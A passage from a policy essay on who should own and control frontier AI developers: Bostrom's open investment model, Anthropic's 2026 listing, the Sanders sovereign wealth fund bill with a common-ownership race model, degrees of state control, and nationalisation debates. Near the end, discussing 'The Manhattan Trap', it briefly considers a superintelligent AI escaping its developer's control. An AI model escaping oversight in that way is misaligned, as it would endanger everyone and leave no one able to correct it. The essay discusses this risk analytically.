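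That comparison is fair, but it leaves out how much the largest owners would hold. If every American held an equal stake in the government project, the 1% of humanity with the largest stakes would hold about 24% of it. The richest 1% own almost half of the world's wealth and probably a larger share of its stocks. Open investment would therefore spread ownership across many more countries but concentrate it more heavily among the very rich. Bostrom's estimate for the government project is generous, since he doubts that the project would stay under democratic control.

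His argument from practicality is stronger, especially if AGI is only a few years away. Negotiating a treaty and building an international laboratory could take longer than that, whereas companies with staff, computers and investors already exist. But most of the parts of his plan that could be done quickly are already in place. Binding promises to foreign owners, or waivers for investors from countries under American sanctions, would need support from the same reluctant politicians as a treaty.

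### Can a host government be trusted with foreigners' shares?

Foreign investors have to worry that the host government will take the company once it becomes valuable enough. Bostrom replies that American law protects property better than it protects international agreements. Roosevelt and Churchill agreed in writing in 1943 and 1944 to share atomic technology, intending to continue after the war, but Congress cut Britain off in 1946. In American courts, a later statute overrides even a ratified treaty. But the Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay for property it takes, and foreign shareholders can sue under it.

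But a government can control a company without owning shares in it. Bostrom's own example is the defence industry, where the United States rarely owns the contractors but can restrict their exports, put inspectors in their factories and require them to fill its orders first. An AI developer might be even more exposed to such control, because it would make huge profits, employ few people and perhaps be blamed for layoffs.

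Anthropic faced a mild form of this in 2026. In late February the Pentagon labelled it a supply chain risk after Amodei refused to remove safeguards from its model, according to SAN's *Going public puts Anthropic’s safety mission under new pressure*. By June the company was sending senior technical staff to Washington to argue against an export control on its models (Fortune, 2026). Both measures restricted whom the company could sell to, though neither took anything from shareholders directly.

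Bostrom argues that his model has two veto points, because a dangerous project needs the consent of both the company and the government, whereas a nationalised project needs only the government's. Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon gives this argument some support, since a government laboratory could hardly have done the same. But the veto belongs to whoever runs the company, so a foreign shareholder who wants it to refuse its host government can only hope that the managers agree.

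### Who gets the money

The most obvious objection to Open Global Investment is that poor people cannot afford many shares. Bostrom agrees that this is unfair, but argues that the realistic alternative, a purely American project, would give most of them nothing. Governments, charities and religious organisations could buy shares on their behalf, and taxes on profits would benefit people who own none.

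Wei Dai, a computer scientist who has long written about AI risk, objected that the plan would legitimise a windfall for founders and early investors who had, in Dai's view, made extinction more likely. Dai had turned down an invitation to invest in Anthropic when it was worth $1 billion, to avoid endorsing another AI company. Bostrom answered that society should not retroactively confiscate money from people who followed the existing rules, but he would accept higher taxes on the very largest gains, provided they stayed well short of 100%.

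Anthropic went public in November 2026 at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion, according to AsiaOne's *Anthropic clinches biggest IPO ever with $105b offering* (2026). That is roughly 1,500 times the valuation Dai turned down, though issuing new shares has diluted the early investors' holdings. Bostrom's reply about existing rules may be legally right, but a windfall this large will be hard to defend politically, and public anger is one reason governments expropriate.

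### What the 2026 listings changed

Anthropic raised $81.3 billion in the offering. Lim (2026), in *Anthropic’s listing draws massive interest from S’pore retail investors*, reports that SpaceX, which owns xAI, had raised $75 billion in June. Lawyers were already working on a listing for OpenAI in September, according to Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?*. Google and Meta have been public for years, so OpenAI is now the only one of the five main American developers whose shares ordinary investors can't buy on an exchange.

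In this respect the industry has moved a long way towards Bostrom's model without anyone adopting it as policy. Foreigners took the opportunity. On one Singapore platform, nearly half the customers who traded American shares on Anthropic's first day of trading traded Anthropic's. Revell (2026), in *Anthropic makes stock market debut*, explains that people who never choose to buy shares in the company will probably come to own a little of it through index funds and retirement plans.

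The amounts are still small. The public offering covered only about 5% of Anthropic, and the company set aside at most 20% of that, or about 1% of the company, for individual investors (the 20% limit is from Revell (2026), *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO*). Amazon and Google together own 28%. Among foreign states, Singapore's sovereign wealth fund GIC holds about 1%, according to Le Fil IA's *Comment Notable Capital, GIC et Baillie Gifford ont massivement misé sur Anthropic* (2026), and Qatar's fund has invested more than once, according to Zawya's *Qatar’s QIA doubles down on Anthropic in $65bln funding round*. Neither country was about to overtake Anthropic. China is the state whose hostility matters most to the race, and its government is not among the known large shareholders.

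Buyers also got very little say. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a single share, held by a company belonging to the seven co-founders, that carries 50.1% of the general vote and no right to profits. The ordinary voting shares together carry the other 49.9%. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) explains that the general vote elects only three of the seven directors, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects the other four. A country with 2% of the company would therefore hold 1% or 2% of a vote that the founders win whenever they agree.

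Bostrom foresaw arrangements like this. He suggested special share classes to persuade founders to list their companies, and he accepts that voting rights can be partly separated from claims on profits. But he wanted both to be widely held, and he expected voting rights to give foreign governments some say over which products a company offers. So far, those governments have bought a claim on Anthropic's profits but have almost no influence over how it develops AI.

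### Competition between the companies

Even if open investment worked perfectly, several companies could still be racing each other. Bostrom deliberately takes no side on whether there should be one developer or many. If competition turns out to be too dangerous, he says, the United States could license a single company, waive antitrust law so that the company could buy its competitors, and use American influence over chip supplies to hold back foreign projects. The chosen company would still be open to investors everywhere.

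This makes the model flexible, but it also weakens the case for it. One of Bostrom's readers pointed out that he lists the approval of today's companies among its advantages, then answers objections by adding measures those companies would hate. Closing every developer but one would be about as unwelcome to the rest as nationalisation. It would also require the government to do most of the difficult work of a state project. The reduction in racing would therefore come from the merger, and wide shareholding would mainly help make the merger acceptable abroad.

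While the companies remain separate, a stock-market listing may even make them race harder. SAN expects tense quarterly calls with investors if competitors pull ahead. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads Anthropic's filing as confirming that the company won't slow down alone, and as adding that it will lose to its rivals unless it automates AI research. The founders' controlling share partly protects them from this pressure, because investors cannot vote them out for moving too slowly, but it equally protects them from shareholders who want them to slow down.

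Bostrom mentions that investors unsure which company will win could buy shares in all the contenders. These investors would have much less reason to want any one company to hurry, but they would need enough votes to influence what the companies do.

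## A public fund that owns half of each company: the Sanders bill

Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* in the U.S. Senate on 18 June 2026. It would put half of each large American AI company into a sovereign wealth fund, an investment fund that belongs to a state, and the fund would have enough votes to influence all of the companies. In a Senate speech earlier that month, *American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, Sanders (2026) argued that the companies had built their models out of humanity's books, code and conversations without paying for them, so the public should share the profits and help decide how AI develops. He did not present the fund as a way to stop companies racing, though it could affect racing a good deal.

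The bill is far from becoming law. It had no cosponsors when Sanders introduced it, according to Columbia Gorge News, and BillTrack50's tracking page, *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (2026), shows it in committee. If it doesn't pass before this Congress ends in early January 2027, it will lapse and Sanders will have to reintroduce it.

### How the fund would get its shares

The tax would fall on any company that takes in more than $200 million a year from AI data centres, AI computing hardware, advanced robotics or "AI services." "AI services" means developing, distributing or selling a model whose training took at least 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Sanders named OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI in *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, but the tax would also cover chip companies such as Nvidia.

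Companies would pay in newly issued shares. American Action Forum's *An End to AI Competition?*, a critique from a centre-right think tank, points out that a company with 100 shares would have to issue another 100 for the fund. Existing shareholders would keep all their shares but own half as much of the company.

The fund would receive the same proportion of every class of share, so it would also dilute founders' special voting rights. Anthropic would presumably have to issue a second share identical to the one that gives its founders 50.1% of the general vote. That would leave the founders with about 25% and the fund with 50%. Exactly half the votes is enough to block a decision but not to pass one. In a company with many small shareholders, however, many of them never vote, so half would usually be enough for control.

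Companies would also owe the fund a matching share for every share they issued later, including those given to staff as pay, although Sanders calls this a one-time tax. Suppose a company is worth $1 trillion after the first payment, with $500 billion belonging to the fund and $500 billion to private owners. It then raises $10 billion from new investors and gives the fund as many shares as it sold. The company is now worth $1,010 billion, of which the fund owns $505 billion and the new investors own $10 billion. The earlier private owners are left with $495 billion, which is $5 billion less than they had before the sale.

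Companies with other businesses would have 90 days to separate them from their AI business. Google's and Meta's AI developers would therefore lose automatic access to advertising profits. They would need outside investors, as Anthropic and OpenAI do, at the same time as the matching rule made outside investment more expensive. This alone could slow the race, because every developer would find it harder to pay for new data centres.

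An Independent Commission for Democratic AI would manage the fund. The president would appoint its seven members, with the Senate's consent, from lists supplied by the Senate majority leader and the Speaker of the House. No more than four could belong to one party, and the president could remove them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. The commission would vote the fund's shares and appoint as many directors to each company's board as those shares allowed. Its goals would be worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency. The fund's directors could put these goals ahead of profit, and shareholders could not sue them for it.

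The bill provides that no payout may require a sale of the fund's shares, which seems to leave the commission free to sell them for other reasons. Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) describes a broader restriction, reporting that the fund would not be allowed to sell its shares.

### Whether it would pay everyone $1,000

Sen. Bernie Sanders's office estimates in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* that the fund would be worth $7 trillion at current valuations, and that paying out 5% a year could give every American more than $1,000. A 5% payout would be $350 billion, or about $1,020 for each of roughly 342 million people. But Congress would have to approve the spending each year and could use the money for housing or health care instead, so people would get the full amount only if the entire payout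 went out in cheques.

The estimate also assumes that the companies would be worth as much after the tax as before it, about $14 trillion in total. Issuing free shares should halve the price of each share, because there would be twice as many, but it doesn't by itself reduce a company's total value. However, investors would expect lower profits from companies whose directors could put other goals first, and they would worry about the cost of raising capital. If the companies lost 30% of their value, the payment would fall to about $715.

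A bigger problem is where the cash would come from. Sanders told reporters that the payments would come out of the companies' dividends, and conceded that many AI companies don't make a profit. The fund would own only half the shares, so the companies would have to pay $700 billion in dividends for it to receive $350 billion. The companies in the S&P 500, an index of the largest listed American companies, paid a total of about $630 billion in 2024. If AI companies paid dividends worth 1% of their value, which would be high for this industry, each American would get about $200. To pay more, the fund would have to sell shares or press the companies for larger dividends, which would leave them less to spend on AI.

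### What owning half of every rival does to competition

Suppose developer A would gain $10 billion by releasing a model early, with less testing, and $8 billion of that would come from customers who would otherwise have bought from developer B. Releasing early would also cost A an expected $4 billion in accidents and lawsuits. A's expected profit would still rise by $6 billion, so managers who care only about A's profit would release early.

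Now suppose they count each dollar of B's profit as worth w dollars of their own. Their gain from releasing early is then 6 − 8w billion dollars, so they still release early if w is below 0.75 but wait if it is above. At w = 1 they treat the two companies as one, and they wait because the early release would cost $4 billion and bring in only $2 billion of new business.

Economists usually derive w by assuming that managers serve each shareholder in proportion to its votes. Suppose the fund owns half of A and half of B, and the rest of A belongs to small investors who have no influence. A's managers answer only to the fund, which gets 50 cents from every dollar that either company earns, so w is 1. But if a founder owns the other half of A and none of B, A's managers have to please both owners.

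- A dollar of A's profit gives 50 cents to each owner. Each has half the votes, so the managers count it as 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5.
- A dollar of B's profit gives 50 cents to the fund and nothing to the founder, so they count it as 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25.
- The weight is 0.25 / 0.5, so w is 0.5, and A still releases early.

In the race model, a developer that cares only about money and gives weight w to its rival's success has an enmity of 1 − w. Raising w from 0 to 0.5 would halve enmity, which could double the leader's safety level. Open Global Investment could hardly achieve this with stakes of a few per cent and almost no votes.

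Researchers disagree about whether managers behave this way. In *Anticompetitive Effects of Common Ownership* (2018), José Azar, Martin Schmalz and Isabel Tecu studied American airlines, whose largest shareholders are often the same few investment funds. They estimated that this overlap raised ticket prices on the average route by 3% to 7% compared with separate ownership.

Patrick Dennis, Kristopher Gerardi and Carola Schenone reached the opposite conclusion in *Common Ownership Does Not Have Anticompetitive Effects in the Airline Industry* (2022). They found that the earlier measure, which combined investors' holdings with each airline's share of the traffic on a route, was linked to prices because of the traffic shares, not the holdings.

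The theory also predicts far more restraint than anyone observes. Matthew Backus, Christopher Conlon and Michael Sinkinson calculated in *Common Ownership in America* (2021) that the average w among the largest American companies should have risen from about 0.2 in 1980 to nearly 0.7 in 2017. Microsoft and Amazon share many of their biggest investors, yet they are spending enormous sums to outdo each other in AI.

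The sceptics probably have the stronger argument about ordinary investment funds, which own perhaps 7% of a company and have no obvious way to tell its managers to compete less. Sanders's fund would have a way, because it would own half of each company and appoint directors. But the bill forbids the commission from using its votes in any way that "coordinates, or has the effect of coordinating," how rivals compete. If the fund's directors at OpenAI and Anthropic both voted for the same six-month delay, they would probably break this rule.

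A delay at one company would be easier to defend, since public safety is among the commission's goals. The fund's directors could hold back a dangerous model even if a rival gained from the delay. That would restrain a reckless company, but companies would still fall behind by slowing down alone, which is the problem they complain about. If Congress wanted the fund to reduce racing, it could rewrite the rule to let the commission make joint decisions on safety while still forbidding it to fix prices.

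The fund would also own no part of Chinese developers, so an American developer would have no more reason than before to welcome the success of DeepSeek or Alibaba.

### A government that lives on AI profits

An owner of every company doesn't care which one wins a customer, but it wants the industry as a whole to earn more. If, in the example, $7 billion of A's $10 billion came from new business and only $3 billion from B, releasing early would bring a net gain of $3 billion even at w = 1. Common ownership removes the incentive to take business from a rival, but not the incentive to open new markets quickly. If the most valuable thing a developer can do is automate work that no AI could do before, much of the pressure to hurry would remain.

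The government would feel this pressure too. It already takes 21 cents of each dollar of company profit through the federal corporate income tax. The fund would give it a claim on half of the remaining 79 cents, raising its share to about 60 cents, before any tax on private shareholders. A president considering a pause would have to weigh the danger of continuing against a large loss of revenue.

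Voters would notice as well. If the fund had been paying $1,000 per person and news of a pause halved the value of AI companies, each person's cheque would shrink by about $500. Alaska has paid its residents a dividend from an oil-funded investment fund since 1982, and its size has become one of the main issues in state elections. Governor Bill Walker roughly halved the dividend in 2016 to help close a budget deficit, and in 2018 Mike Dunleavy won the governorship after promising to pay back what people had missed.

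Sanders's other AI bill would face this conflict. In September he and Representative Greg Casar proposed to ban superintelligence permanently and to pause the most advanced AI until a new federal department had set safety rules, as Cappelletti (2026) reports in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*. Much of the $7 trillion reflects what investors hope the companies will build next, so the ban would probably shrink the fund. Sanders said then that Trump was "mainly concerned about the economic implications of a slowdown," and the wealth fund would give every later president more reason to share that concern.

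A government can also help a company it owns in less visible ways. In 2025, the US government took a 10% stake in the chipmaker Intel. Patterson and Mallaby discuss this case in *Why Washington Is Considering a Stake in OpenAI*, a Council on Foreign Relations podcast. Mallaby cites a report that the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, then called technology executives and urged them to consider Intel when they next needed chips. He worries that a government might help a company it owns even when doing so harms national security. A regulator would face the same temptation when deciding whether to block one of the fund's own companies from releasing a model.

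Public ownership would not necessarily speed AI up. A government also bears losses from a disaster that private shareholders mostly don't, and the commission's goals would include safety. But to slow AI down, commissioners would have to use their power against the financial interests of the Treasury and of everyone who received a cheque.

### Objections and replies

The American Action Forum objects that politics would replace merit. It argues that suppliers would compete for the White House's favour, and that AI companies could use the government's seat on their boards to win contracts or to lobby for rules that keep out new competitors. It also calls common ownership "generally illegal," which is too strong, since investment funds routinely own shares in competing companies. Its objection to shared directors is stronger, because Section 8 of the Clayton Act generally forbids one person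 to sit on the boards of two competitors, and it is hard to see how representatives with identical instructions could avoid coordinating.

Defenders of public stakes reply that AI companies already make political decisions without the public's involvement. Wilkins and Tucker (2026), in *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy*, argue that the real question is whether people get a meaningful say in how a handful of companies change work and public debate. They point to Volkswagen and Renault, which are partly state-owned, as evidence that public shareholders can help keep jobs at home. Critics could cite the same examples, because they expect the commission to protect jobs at the expense of profit.

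The commission's independence is also less secure than it looks. Leaders of the majority party in each chamber would supply all the lists of candidates. The minority would be consulted on five of the seven seats but could not submit its own list. Since 2020, the Supreme Court has also struck down limits on the president's power to remove the heads of two other agencies, though each had a single director.

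The Congressional Research Service warned in a report that companies and shareholders could also challenge the transfer as unconstitutional, according to IANS's *US bill seeks 50 pc stake in AI companies* (2026).

The technology industry mainly resists giving up control. The largest companies did not answer Columbia Gorge News's questions about the bill, but their own proposals are much milder. OpenAI has suggested a public wealth fund that would give every citizen a stake in AI's growth, and Anthropic has suggested national wealth funds with stakes in AI. Amodei, who expects that many people may eventually need long-term income support, suggested funding it by taxing AI companies or raising capital gains tax. All of these proposals would share the money but leave the companies' managers in charge. Sanders replied that the public also needs "the ability to stand up and say no."

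### Trump's stakes

The Trump administration has already been buying stakes in companies, which makes Sanders's idea sound less radical. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Washington's Growing Portfolio* counts $26.7 billion of announced government investments across thirty deals since January 2025, in industries from chips to critical minerals. In February 2025 Trump also ordered officials to plan a national sovereign wealth fund, though by June 2026 they had not set one up.

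In early June, Trump said that the government would also look into taking stakes in AI developers, as a partnership with the American public. By July, Altman was reportedly proposing that the leading AI companies each give the government 5% of their shares (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*). Anthropic and the administration both denied having discussed a stake in Anthropic. In an interview published on 1 October, Trump ruled out nationalising the AI companies, but when asked about taking shares in OpenAI and Anthropic, he answered, "I might. Maybe I could do that" (Stan, 2026, *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic*). He said the government had made about $60 billion on Intel.

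The government can't collect that profit until it sells, and a large sale would push the price down. Most of the administration's stakes also give it little control. Jefferies' *When Washington Takes a Stake* describes them as typically small and deliberately passive, except for a "golden share" in U.S. Steel that gives the government special governance rights.

A passive 5% stake in every developer may lead to more racing than the Sanders bill would. It would give the government a reason to want faster growth but no votes it could use to make the companies compete less fiercely. A stake in OpenAI alone would be even worse, because the government would profit when OpenAI beat its American rivals. Mallaby suspects this is part of the appeal for Altman, since investors would expect the government to steer contracts to a company it partly owned.

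The practice may well outlast Trump. Harder (2026), in *Democrats debate taking a page from Trump's economic playbook*, reports that Democrats gained new power to scrutinise his investments after the November midterms, even as his approach was winning converts. Mueller (2026), in *Trump turned the government into an investor. Democrats have shopping plans, too*, reports that progressives looking to the 2028 election are already considering how they would use such stakes for their own ends.

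## A United States government project

The fund in Sanders's bill would own half of every large AI company but could not lawfully tell them all to slow down together. A government that took over AI development could decide the pace itself, at least at home. Supporters call this a Manhattan Project for AI and opponents call it nationalisation, but both terms cover very different arrangements. The differences that matter for the race are who owns the model weights, who decides when to train and release a model, and whether rival companies survive.

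### Five degrees of state control

| Arrangement | Who owns the weights | Who decides on training and release | Do rival companies survive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Procurement contract with conditions | The company | The company, though the government can set terms for its own use | Yes |
| Order under the Defense Production Act | The company | The company, except for work the order compels | Yes |
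| Golden share or board seat | The company | The managers, subject to a government veto or vote | Yes |
| Merged public-private project | The government or a joint body, depending on the founding contract | A joint board or a government director | Not as separate frontier developers |
| Full nationalisation | The government | The government | Only those it chooses not to take |

A procurement contract gives the government only a customer's power. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each, according to Forever Wars' *How To Expropriate An Artificial Intelligence Oligarchy*. Companies like OpenAI were spending more than $10 billion a year, so they could survive losing one.

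The Defense Production Act, a Korean War law, lets the president direct private companies in the name of national defence. The government routinely uses it to have its orders filled first when it buys something a company already sells. The president can also make a company accept a contract, and can allocate materials, services and facilities. Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*, notes that these broader powers are largely untested and that presidents have barely used allocation since the Korean War. Allocation could matter a good deal for AI, because a president might try to use it to decide which developer gets scarce chips. The act expires unless Congress keeps extending it.

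A golden share is a single share that carries a veto over certain decisions. The one in U.S. Steel lets the president stop the company from moving its headquarters, among other things. In an AI developer, the veto could cover large training runs or releases. A government with a golden share in every American developer could hold them all back at once, and it would have no claim on their profits that might make it reluctant to do so. This may be the cheapest way on the list to slow the whole American industry. But the government couldn't use a veto to make a company share its safety research, and an ordinary board seat is weaker still, because the other directors can outvote one official.

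In the Manhattan Project, the government owned the factories and the bomb, but contractors ran most of the sites. DuPont built and operated the plutonium works at Hanford for its costs plus a fee of one dollar. An AI version might put the leading companies' researchers and computers under a government director, while the companies kept selling older or smaller models.

Full nationalisation would almost certainly need an act of Congress. In 1952 President Truman seized most of the country's steel mills to keep them running during the Korean War, and the Supreme Court ruled against him because Congress had not authorised the seizure. The Defense Production Act once included a power to requisition property, but Congress let that power lapse in 1953.

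### From a forecast to a recommendation

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness* that by 2026 or 2027 the US government would be considering whether it needed its own AGI programme, and would then commit fully to one. He thought a joint venture between the government, AI developers and cloud companies was more likely than a literal seizure.

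In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to get to AGI first. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) cites this as an example of the view it opposes, that a country serves its own interests by racing. The programme's name was misleading, because the commission's specific proposals were long-term federal contracts for AI, cloud and data-centre companies and top priority for their supplies under the Defense Production Act, which would have left the companies racing each other with more money.

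### What Washington has done so far

By early December 2026 the government had not nationalised any AI company or started its own project to build AGI. The programme that looks most like such a project is the Genesis Mission, which Trump launched by executive order in November 2025. The order, reproduced in Ballotpedia's *Executive Order* (2025), describes America as being in "a race for global technology dominance" in AI. New India Abroad's *Trump launches ‘genesis mission’ to drive AI-led US innovation* lists national laboratories, private companies, universities and national security facilities among the participants. The Department of Energy leads the work, which includes training models on federal scientific data and using them for research. The Genesis Mission therefore develops scientific tools rather than frontier AI, and it does not change the race between companies.

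The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic came closer to compulsion. The Pentagon had originally agreed to a contract that ruled out using Anthropic's Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth directed that, within 180 days, all the department's AI contracts allow "any lawful use". On 24 February he met Amodei and threatened to invoke the Defense Production Act unless Anthropic gave way by that Friday.

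Rozenshtein argues that the legal answer depended on what Hegseth wanted. If he wanted the same model without the contractual limits, he could call it an existing product on new terms, and the act's broad language on allocation arguably favoured him. If he wanted Anthropic to retrain Claude without its safeguards, that looked much more like ordering a new product, and it might also have violated the company's freedom of speech. Rozenshtein adds that Hegseth didn't need to win in court if the threat was credible enough to change Anthropic's behaviour.

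The Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk and offered OpenAI a contract with comparable conditions, according to AI Productivity's *Pentagon Threatens Defense Production Act on AI Companies*. It is hard to see how a company can be both a security risk and so essential that the government must compel its help. But the Pentagon could maintain these conflicting positions because it had other suppliers. Other leading developers had reportedly accepted its terms for unclassified work, and xAI had accepted them for classified work too. A government with several competing suppliers has little need to nationalise any of them.

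In the summer, officials went beyond the military's own use of AI. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* reports that Washington twice restricted or delayed access to frontier models over fears about hacking, first with Anthropic's Fable and Mythos and then with OpenAI's GPT-5.6. The government had only a voluntary system for such cases. An executive order of 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, gave the Treasury and two security agencies 60 days to prepare it. Under this system, the agencies write a secret benchmark, which the National Security Agency uses to decide which models count as frontier models, according to heise online's *Trump grants exclusive access to new AI before anyone else*. Developers can ask whether a model they are still working on is likely to qualify.

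In these cases the government acted as a regulator, late in the process. A developer that can't release a model can still use it to speed up its own research, which is the part of the race that the companies say worries them most.

The heads of the three leading developers want a more regular system. According to Axios, Amodei wants a federal agency that could block a release, as the aviation regulator can ground a plane. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind prefers a standards body that the industry pays for and the government oversees. Altman wants an American-led international forum to certify companies and countries. None of these bodies would build or own a model.

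The Super Intelligence Force is a policy task force and, despite its name, not a developer either. It followed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight, which Trump and six companies signed in late September (Mascellino (2026), *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). On 4 October Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of the task force, which is meant to coordinate federal policy and keep America in the lead, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). On 15 October it adopted a charter that gave it 120 days, until mid-February 2027, to settle how the government should handle AI, but the meeting did not discuss new laws or rules (Stan (2026), *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*).

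On 3 December the six companies (OpenAI, Google, SpaceX, Meta, Anthropic and Nvidia) agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Their board committees have until the end of January to meet and review compliance. The News International's *Trump administration's latest AI move puts six major tech companies on clock* (2026) notes that the accord is non-binding and unclear about what happens to a company that ignores it. Still, the main American developers all have the same deadlines, so none should lose much ground to the others by complying. Andrew Ferguson, the FTC chair, helps lead the task force, which may make the companies less nervous about antitrust enforcement by the government, though not about private lawsuits.

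### Should the government take over?

Spencer Ackerman, a national security journalist, thinks all this falls far short. In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (Ackerman, 2026), he argues that a handful of oligarchs control a weapon of mass destruction. He cites Hubinger's estimate of the extinction risk and a bill that Anthropic has promoted. By his account, the bill would let regulators block a model only if it risked killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing $1 billion of damage.

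His best argument is about accountability. Outsiders can't see into the companies, so they have to guess whether the warnings of catastrophe are sincere or meant to impress investors. If the warnings are sincere, the owners are risking the lives of people who never agreed to it, and if not, they are misleading the public about a technology on which much of the economy now depends. Either would be a reason not to leave them in charge. Another reason is that, in the race model, a sole developer can take every precaution without falling behind a rival.

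Ackerman's method is much weaker. In a longer version, *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (2026), he writes that the government can use the Defense Production Act to seize the companies, and that it should pay the owners nothing. But the act no longer includes a power to seize companies, and the Fifth Amendment forbids taking them without compensation.

In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders (2026) argue that both companies began as safer alternatives to corporate AI and then gave in to the same market incentives. Anthropic's record listing in November suggests that investors have not yet rejected the company. Altman has said "it might be better if building AGI were a government project," according to Slashdot's *AI CEOs Worry the Government Will Nationalize AI*.

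Adam Thierer's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published by the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, opposes both "hard" nationalisation, meaning outright ownership, and "soft" forms such as equity stakes. Thierer argues that people discover which ideas work through competition. Under nationalisation, officials would have to choose which companies and technical approaches to support, and he thinks they would probably choose badly. He prefers broad taxes and rules that apply to everyone.

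The objection about lost innovation won't persuade Ackerman, because someone who wants AI to slow down may not mind losing some. The objection is more troubling when applied to safety, because several companies now try different ways of controlling their models, and a single project might commit itself to one that fails.

Thierer also warns that nationalisation could threaten freedom, and the Pentagon dispute supports this warning. After nationalisation, the officials who wanted Anthropic's limits on surveillance removed would own the model. Ackerman is also alarmed at how deeply AI is becoming part of the security state, and he hopes a revived American left would carry out the expropriation. But nobody can guarantee that the left would win the next election or stay in power after it.

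Some on the left reject his solution altogether. Jacobin's *The Socialist Case Against Nationalizing AI* (2026) argues that employers use AI to cheapen labour and concentrate power, and that public ownership would not change what the technology is for.

### The Manhattan Trap

Merging the American developers would end the race between them, but China would still be a competitor. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2025) argue that an American project to win the race to superintelligence (AI that vastly exceeds people at nearly all mental tasks) would be self-defeating. They accept the assumptions behind the case for racing and try to show that these are reasons not to race.

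**The first assumption is that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage.** This requires AI capabilities to advance too quickly for other states to catch up, and the AI to undermine nuclear deterrence. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum question whether winning the race would allow complete domination. If it wouldn't, the danger that Katzke and Futerman describe is smaller, but so is the reason to race. A government might still nationalise AI for another purpose, such as stopping its own companies from racing. The argument applies to such a project only if Beijing mistakes it for a bid for dominance, which it easily could.

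**The second is that states are rational, well informed and concerned above all with survival.** China would then see an American project as a threat to its existence, and might attack data centres or chip factories before the project succeeded. Katzke and Futerman consider three ways to avoid this outcome.

- China might not realise what superintelligence could do. But then it wouldn't be racing, and America would have no need to.
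- America might hide its progress. But a project this size would be visible in its construction, energy use and supply chains.
- China might expect to win. But then the race would be very close, with no time to spare for safety.

America gains no lasting lead if Chinese spies can steal the project's work, and China has more reason to attack if they can't. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) adds that a race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to turn into war.

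The best reply is that China should be frightened already. If superintelligence brings domination, it does so whether the Pentagon or OpenAI builds it, yet China has not bombed any American data centres. Its leaders may doubt that superintelligence would bring domination, think it is still some way off, or fear retaliation too much to attack. Nationalisation would probably add to the existing danger, because a military programme would look more threatening than a company selling office software, and moving the work to a few secure sites would make it an easier target.

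**Katzke and Futerman then argue that the winner could lose control of its own AI.** An AI able to overpower every army would be catastrophic if it escaped control. The rapid progress needed to create one would also leave little time to develop new safeguards, and methods that worked on earlier systems might fail. A defender of nationalisation can answer that a project with no domestic rivals could use its lead to be careful. That is a good answer if the lead over China is large and the project's leaders are willing to slow down, but leaders with orders to beat China may not be willing.

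**Even an AI that stayed under control could end American democracy.** The few people in charge of it would have the same advantage over other Americans that America had over other countries, which would make a coup much easier. This risk is at least as good an argument against letting a company build superintelligence, since voters can't remove a chief executive. It is also an argument against a secret government project, which Congress and the courts would struggle to oversee.

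Because of these dangers, Katzke and Futerman argue that the race between states is a trust dilemma rather than a prisoner's dilemma. In a trust dilemma, each side holds back if the other does, which is the pattern Roussel and colleagues find in their Trust region. In Katzke and Futerman's example, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0.

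If America thinks China will hold back with probability p, holding back is worth 10p to America and racing is worth 2p + (1 − p), or 1 + p. Holding back is better if p is above 1/9, or about 11%, so even quite poor verification could be enough.

But that result depends heavily on valuing a lone win at 2. If winning alone were worth 9, America would need to be more than 50% confident that China would not race. If it were worth more than 10, racing would be better whatever China did, which is the prisoner's dilemma that advocates of racing have in mind. So the disagreement is largely about how bad winning would be. An official who expects an American victory to protect democracy will value it far above 2, and Katzke and Futerman have to persuade that official that war, loss of control or a coup is likely enough to lower that value.

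They also need an agreement that states can verify. Arms control often fails because inspections reveal military secrets, and it works best when the banned activity is easy to distinguish from civilian work. Katzke and Futerman think a superintelligence project would be easy to distinguish, since it would need enormous data centres that satellites can see. They acknowledge that this could change if developers learn to train such a system across many sites or with much less computing power.

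Inspectors would already find it hard to tell permitted work from forbidden work, because the companies working towards superintelligence also sell AI to the public, often from the same data centres. This favours a government project, since a dedicated programme at known sites would be easier to monitor than half a dozen companies. But the programme would have to be open to inspection, and military programmes rarely are.

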